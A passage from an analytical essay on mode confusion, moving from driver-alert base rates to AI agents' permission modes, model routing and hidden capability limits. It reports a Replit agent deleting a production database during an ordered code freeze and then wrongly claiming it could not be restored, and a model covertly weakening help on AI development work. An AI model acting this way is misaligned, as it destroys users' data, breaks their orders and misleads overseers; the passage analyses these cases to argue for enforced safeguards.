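As with runtime monitors, even a well-designed signal will produce mostly false alerts if hazards are rare. Suppose a car meets a hazard it cannot handle in one minute out of 1,000. Its alert catches 90% of these hazards and sounds in 1% of the other minutes. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%.$$

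In 100,000 minutes of driving, the driver hears 90 real alerts and 999 false ones. That is an alert about every hour and a half, and a real one about every 18 hours. Kunze and colleagues warn of the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to a warning that is usually false.

The designer can require stronger evidence before the alert sounds, but the alert will then miss more hazards. Suppose a stricter alert catches 60% of hazards and sounds in 0.05% of the minutes without a hazard.

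| Per 100,000 minutes | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Hazards with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alert | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| Strict alert | 60 | 50 | 55% | 40 |

Drivers would take the strict alert more seriously, but it leaves four times as many hazards unannounced.

### A threshold for each action

Whether 8% is too low depends on how the driver is meant to respond to the alert. Suppose a response has a downside of size $c$ and prevents a harm of size $H$. It is worth making if the probability of the hazard exceeds $c/H$. The next table uses invented values of $c$ for a Level 3 car whose driver is reading, with $H$ set at 1,000.

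| Action | Cost | Worthwhile if the hazard is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the road | 5 | 0.5% |
| Put hands on the wheel | 20 | 2% |
| Take over the driving | 150 | 15% |
| Stop the car | 500 | 50% |

On these numbers, the sensitive alert justifies asking the driver to hold the wheel but not to take over, while the strict alert justifies either request. The car could use both alerts, with a soft prompt to hold the wheel at the lower threshold and an urgent one to take over at the higher threshold. About 3% of the alerts that reach only the lower threshold would be real, which is still enough to justify the soft prompt.

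The calculation is too simple in one respect, because looking at the road helps only if the driver then acts. But it shows why using a single confidence threshold for every purpose is poor design. Some experimental evidence also supports passing on uncertain information. In a test of a tactile display for drivers in poor visibility, people did better when the display conveyed such information than when it gave no signal below a set level of confidence.

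Prompts that name an action are a kind of command, and wrong commands were the most harmful in the icing experiment. An unnecessary request to look at the road or hold the wheel does little harm, but a wrong instruction to brake or swerve could itself cause a crash.

The driver also needs time to act. The heartbeat reached its maximum 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the car still had more than a kilometre to go. In the Volvo experiments, drivers had about three seconds from the moment the obstacle appeared. A confidence display suits conditions that last for a while, such as fog or worn markings, better than it suits sudden obstacles.

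### Eyes on the display

A visual display can also take the driver's eyes off the road. Drivers with the heartbeat display spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. They reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking for changes. In the French study, drivers with the extra signals spent 10% of their viewing time on the instrument cluster before bends, compared with 2% for drivers without them.

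The consequences of looking at a confidence display depend on the level of automation. The heartbeat display mostly took attention from the tablet, which a Level 3 driver is allowed to use. A Level 2 driver is already supposed to be watching the road, so looking at a confidence display probably means looking away from the road.

Drivers may also begin to rely on the absence of an alert. With the sensitive alert, the chance of a hazard in a minute without an alert is only about one in 9,900, so a driver might reasonably feel safe. But the alert still misses ten of every 100 hazards.

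Suppose Level 2 drivers without a display notice 95 of every 100 hazards by watching the road. With a display that announces 90 of the 100, they respond to every real alert. They are then safer only if they also notice more than half of the ten unannounced hazards. If false alerts have taught them to ignore one real alert in ten, they miss nine announced hazards and are worse off with the display even if they notice all ten unannounced ones. An experiment that includes only failures the display correctly announces cannot detect this loss.

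Some designs try to reduce the need to look down. Kunze and colleagues recommend displays that drivers can perceive in their peripheral vision. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three ways of guiding a Level 3 driver's gaze back to the road from another task on a head-up display. Overlays on the road can also help drivers see what the car has recognised. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* mentions one that improved situation awareness without changing trust or mental load.

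Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose detecting when a user trusts a system too much or too little, and giving a cue only then. This would reduce the number of alerts, but in a car it depends on assessing the driver correctly, which Ford's monitoring system failed to do in San Antonio.

Tying each level of confidence to an action also helps the formal method. If the display has four levels and each gives the driver a different duty, the levels are modes, and an analyst can list them even if nobody can identify modes in the network underneath. A program could then check whether the car can change level without a signal, or whether the same road and the same display can go with two different duties. It could not check whether the car is at the right level for the road. For that, the manufacturer needs records of success and failure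 at each level, kept separately for conditions such as low sun and worn markings, because an overall average could hide the failures in them.

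## Does the analysis apply to AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as editing files and running commands. Its user can be wrong about what it may do without asking, which model is doing the work, or how well it will do the job. Ordinary code usually sets the permissions and chooses the model, so an analyst can write both down. Performance depends on the language model itself, which has no list of modes.

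### Six permission modes

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its permission modes determine which actions it can take without asking the user. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands |
| Plan | Read files and explore, but not edit until the user approves a plan |
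| Auto | Almost anything that a second model, the classifier, does not block |
| Don't ask | Only what the settings approve in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, without checks |

Pressing Shift+Tab moves the session from "Manual" to "accept edits" to "plan", then to "bypass permissions" and "auto" if the session offers them, and back to "Manual". The user can select "don't ask" only at startup. A status bar shows the current mode. In the analysis, the keypress is a command and the status bar is an observation. The machine model has six states, compared with eight for the gearbox.

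One of Byrnes and Sturton's four properties is that the mode must not change while the user does nothing. Claude Code violates this property in at least three ways.

| Change without user input | Cause | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters plan mode | The agent's own decision | Status bar |
| Auto mode pauses and the agent starts asking | The classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in total | Permission prompt |
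| Auto mode ends | An administrator's new setting reaches the session | Message |

To predict when auto mode will pause, a user would have to track both counts, which can combine in 57 ways before a pause, compared with the five states a driver needs for the gearbox. But full control doesn't require counting, because a user who knows that a prompt may appear at any time is ready for it.

These changes also seem harmless because they mostly restrict the agent. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the agent can enter plan mode without permission but needs the user's approval to leave it. This suggests a weaker rule for agents, under which a mode change without user input may remove permissions but not add them.

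Even the weaker rule may not hold, because the modes can't be ranked simply from strict to permissive. Plan mode blocks edits that a user could approve one by one in Manual. But where auto mode is available, the classifier by default reviews shell commands during planning, while in Manual the user would be asked about most of them. So if the agent moves from Manual to plan mode, the user no longer gets to approve some commands. An analyst could find this by comparing the permissions before and after every transition.

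The return to auto mode after a pause is a more likely source of confusion. In Manual, a user who answers a prompt with a plain "yes" approves one command and stays in Manual. Anthropic explains that when auto mode has paused, approving the command also resumes auto mode, so the next action may run without a prompt. The user's approval satisfies the rule, but the user may not know that it resumed auto mode.

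Shift+Tab has a similar problem. In plan mode it normally moves the session to the next mode, but if the agent has just presented a plan, the same key approves the plan and the agent starts editing. An attentive user can tell the two situations apart by the visible prompt, but a user who presses the key out of habit may not notice the difference.

The most serious mismatch is in what "plan mode" means. In most sessions, the software blocks edits during planning. In an interactive terminal session where bypass permissions is available, even if the user has not switched it on, the software does not enforce this block. The agent still has instructions not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt. The status bar shows the same label whether edits are impossible or only discouraged. If the user believes they are impossible, the user model lacks an event that the machine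 can produce, and full control fails.

An update can also change the starting mode. Older versions of Claude Code started in Manual, but recent ones start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless a setting selects another. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens. A user who misses the notice and ignores the status bar is mistaken about the mode from the first step.

### Which model is answering?

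A product may also pass a request to a different model. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, was several models behind a program called a router. Many users assumed it was a single model, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI described a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and the user's wording, such as "think hard about this". Once users reached a usage limit, smaller versions handled their requests.

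A user can send a message no matter which model is answering. As with the video recorder, a user who knows almost nothing about the router therefore has full control in the formal sense. The analyst therefore has to label each state with the model that is answering.

OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning settings. The Decoder reported that users could also see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing another switch, for sensitive and emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that this switch applied to one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). He also said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", but a user who does not suspect a switch has no reason to ask.

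One argument for switching automatically is that most people don't choose for themselves. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by The Decoder, the router raised the share of users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users and those on its cheaper Go plan, saying these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source cited by The Decoder said the slow answers had reduced daily use.

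The rules for switching kept changing. With GPT-5.5, the "Instant" setting could still send a question to the reasoning model, and OpenAI noted that brief reasoning might not be visible to the user. In a later version, Instant on the Plus and Pro plans no longer moves to a higher thinking level automatically. OpenAI states that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" won't change the level either, although it can still switch for safety. A user who learned the phrase in 2025 now has a user model that includes a transition the machine no longer has.

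Some model switches protect against misuse. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, automated monitors sent requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned that legitimate work might also trigger the switch. At the time, only a test version of one client displayed a notice of the switch, and the other clients were due to follow within days. Until then, a developer using another client could have been working with the weaker model without knowing it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead displays a message about extra safety checks and may offer a retry with a weaker model, which the user can decline.

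Conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 switch to another model automatically when a safety classifier flags certain kinds of request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a notice at the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause the switch. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead and they decide what to do, so the mode changes only at their command.

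The two companies' switches also last for different lengths of time. Suppose the fifth of 20 messages in a conversation triggers a switch. Under the per-message routing that Turley described, the other model writes one answer, provided nothing else triggers a switch. In Claude, the less capable model stays selected until the user switches back, so it writes 16 answers if the user does nothing. Someone used to ChatGPT could understand Claude's notice and still be wrong about which model answers the sixth message.

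The clearest hidden change happened within a single model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in its safety documentation that the model would give deliberately weakened help with some advanced AI development work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the restriction was "not visible to the user", unlike the model's limits on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

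As with the silent gear shift, no user model could have tracked this restriction. Users who read the documentation could know that the restriction existed, but not whether it had affected a particular answer. A poor answer might mean that the safeguard was active, that the task was too hard or that the question was unclear. Hidden limits also make it harder for users to learn what an AI model is good at.

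### A freeze that froze nothing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He posted that it had deleted his entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown", LatestLY reported. A code freeze is a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to The Stack, he asked how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders".

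In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database and called this "unacceptable". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. According to Fortune (2025), Replit announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better recovery of earlier versions, and a "planning-only" mode. Masad also acknowledged the complaint about the freeze.

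Lemkin and Masad agreed on the main event, but Lemkin described an agent that disobeyed an order, while Masad's repairs addressed the lack of a barrier between the agent and the live data. Divergence analysis supports Masad's choice of repair. Lemkin's user model had a "frozen" state in which the agent could not change anything. The machine had no such state, or at least none that stopped the deletion. His instruction was text input to the language model, and the commands that could delete the database still worked.

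An instruction can make an action less likely, but a mode enforced by software can make it impossible. Suppose an agent is told to observe a freeze on database changes, and 99.99% of its actions comply. If the actions are independent, there is an 18% chance that it breaks the freeze at least once in 2,000 actions. If software blocks every command that could change the database, the chance is zero however long the project lasts.

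If a Claude Code user in auto mode writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, the classifier treats the message as a reason to block matching actions. But the software doesn't store the instruction as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and the message may disappear when a long conversation is shortened to save space. The user may then believe the instruction still applies when it no longer does. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a "deny rule", which the software applies in every mode.

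The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be restored because every version was gone. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, and Lemkin himself posted that the rollback had worked after all. A user who believed the agent could have abandoned data that was still there.

An agent's statements about its own abilities therefore need checking like any other answer, and so do its explanations. When Lemkin asked why the deletion had happened, the agent said in one reply that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A language model can produce a plausible reason like this whether or not it is the real cause, so the reason is weak evidence for an investigator. An agent's confident statements need the same calibration test as a car's confidence display.

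### Guessing where a model will succeed

Users mostly judge an agent's competence from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference. Let $b(x \mid f)$ be a person's estimate of the chance that model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly, and $b(x \mid x', f)$ the estimate after seeing its answer to another question, $x'$. The change in belief is

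$$\Delta = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f).$$

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks in subjects from mathematics to law.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs likely to change them and used more of those. The program could find such pairs because people's inferences followed patterns, which suggests that a user's beliefs about competence can be modelled.

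For divergence analysis, the lack of change matters as much as the patterns. If one weakness makes an agent fail at two tasks that look unrelated, a user who sees it fail at one may still trust it with the other.

Vafa and colleagues then used their model of human inference to predict which questions people would give to different language models. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but could do worse when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction.

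An example with invented numbers, adapted from one in the paper, shows how this can happen. A user has 30 arithmetic questions, 30 on basic calculus and 30 on advanced calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. The user realises this and gives it only the arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. Model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The user sees it solve a hard problem, assumes it can do the easier ones, and gives it all 90. It gets 60 right and 30 wrong.

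If each right answer scores 1 point and each wrong one loses $c$ points, Model A scores 30 and Model B scores $60 - 30c$. Model B can answer everything that Model A can, but it scores higher only if $c$ is below 1. Its wrong answers repeat the mistake of the driver who trusted lane centring on worn markings.

This study is from 2024, and its models are now old. It used single questions with one right answer, put to unnamed models, and its final comparison simulated people's choices instead of observing them. People who use one agent every day may have learned its weaknesses better than someone who has seen one answer. But an agent's task often has many steps, which gives users another way to misjudge the agent.

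Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the task.

| Steps in the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

A user who has watched an agent complete several ten-step tasks may give it one with 300 steps and expect a similar result. Agents can sometimes detect and correct their errors, so their success rate may fall more slowly with task length than it would if they couldn't. But the agent doesn't change mode at any particular number of steps, and the status bar looks the same throughout.

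So far, the only way to learn about this kind of competence is to sample it. A developer can run an agent many times on tasks of different kinds and lengths, in a copy of the user's files, and publish the success rates. In a restricted setting, developers might also use the query-based methods of Verma and colleagues to find the conditions under which an action works. But users can ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything, so no list of tasks is complete. Testers also need to record which model handled each task, because a fallback to another model could otherwise mix the two models' results.

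### Is "mode" the wrong word?

One could object that the word "mode" is misleading here because it suggests a short list of stable states with known rules. That is roughly what Lemkin expected from a freeze, and a user who sees "plan mode on" may likewise assume that the software prevents edits. If people describe an agent's failures as a mode, such as a "careless mode", they may look for a switch or a warning sign that does not exist. On this view, it would be better to talk only about permissions and probabilities of success.

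The objection is right about an agent's competence. An agent, like any learned controller, has modes by Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, but probably too many to be useful. Calling each pattern of success and failure a mode would not help anyone predict the next failure.

For permissions and model switches, though, the word is still useful. An analyst who tried to diagram the "frozen" state of Replit's agent would have had to identify the code that blocked changes, and would have discovered that the state was missing before anyone lost data. Diagramming "plan mode" in the same way shows that the name covers two different machines.

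The word "mode" is safest for states that ordinary code enforces. If the agent has only been instructed not to edit, the interface could show "asked not to edit" instead of "plan mode on", so that users know to keep a backup.
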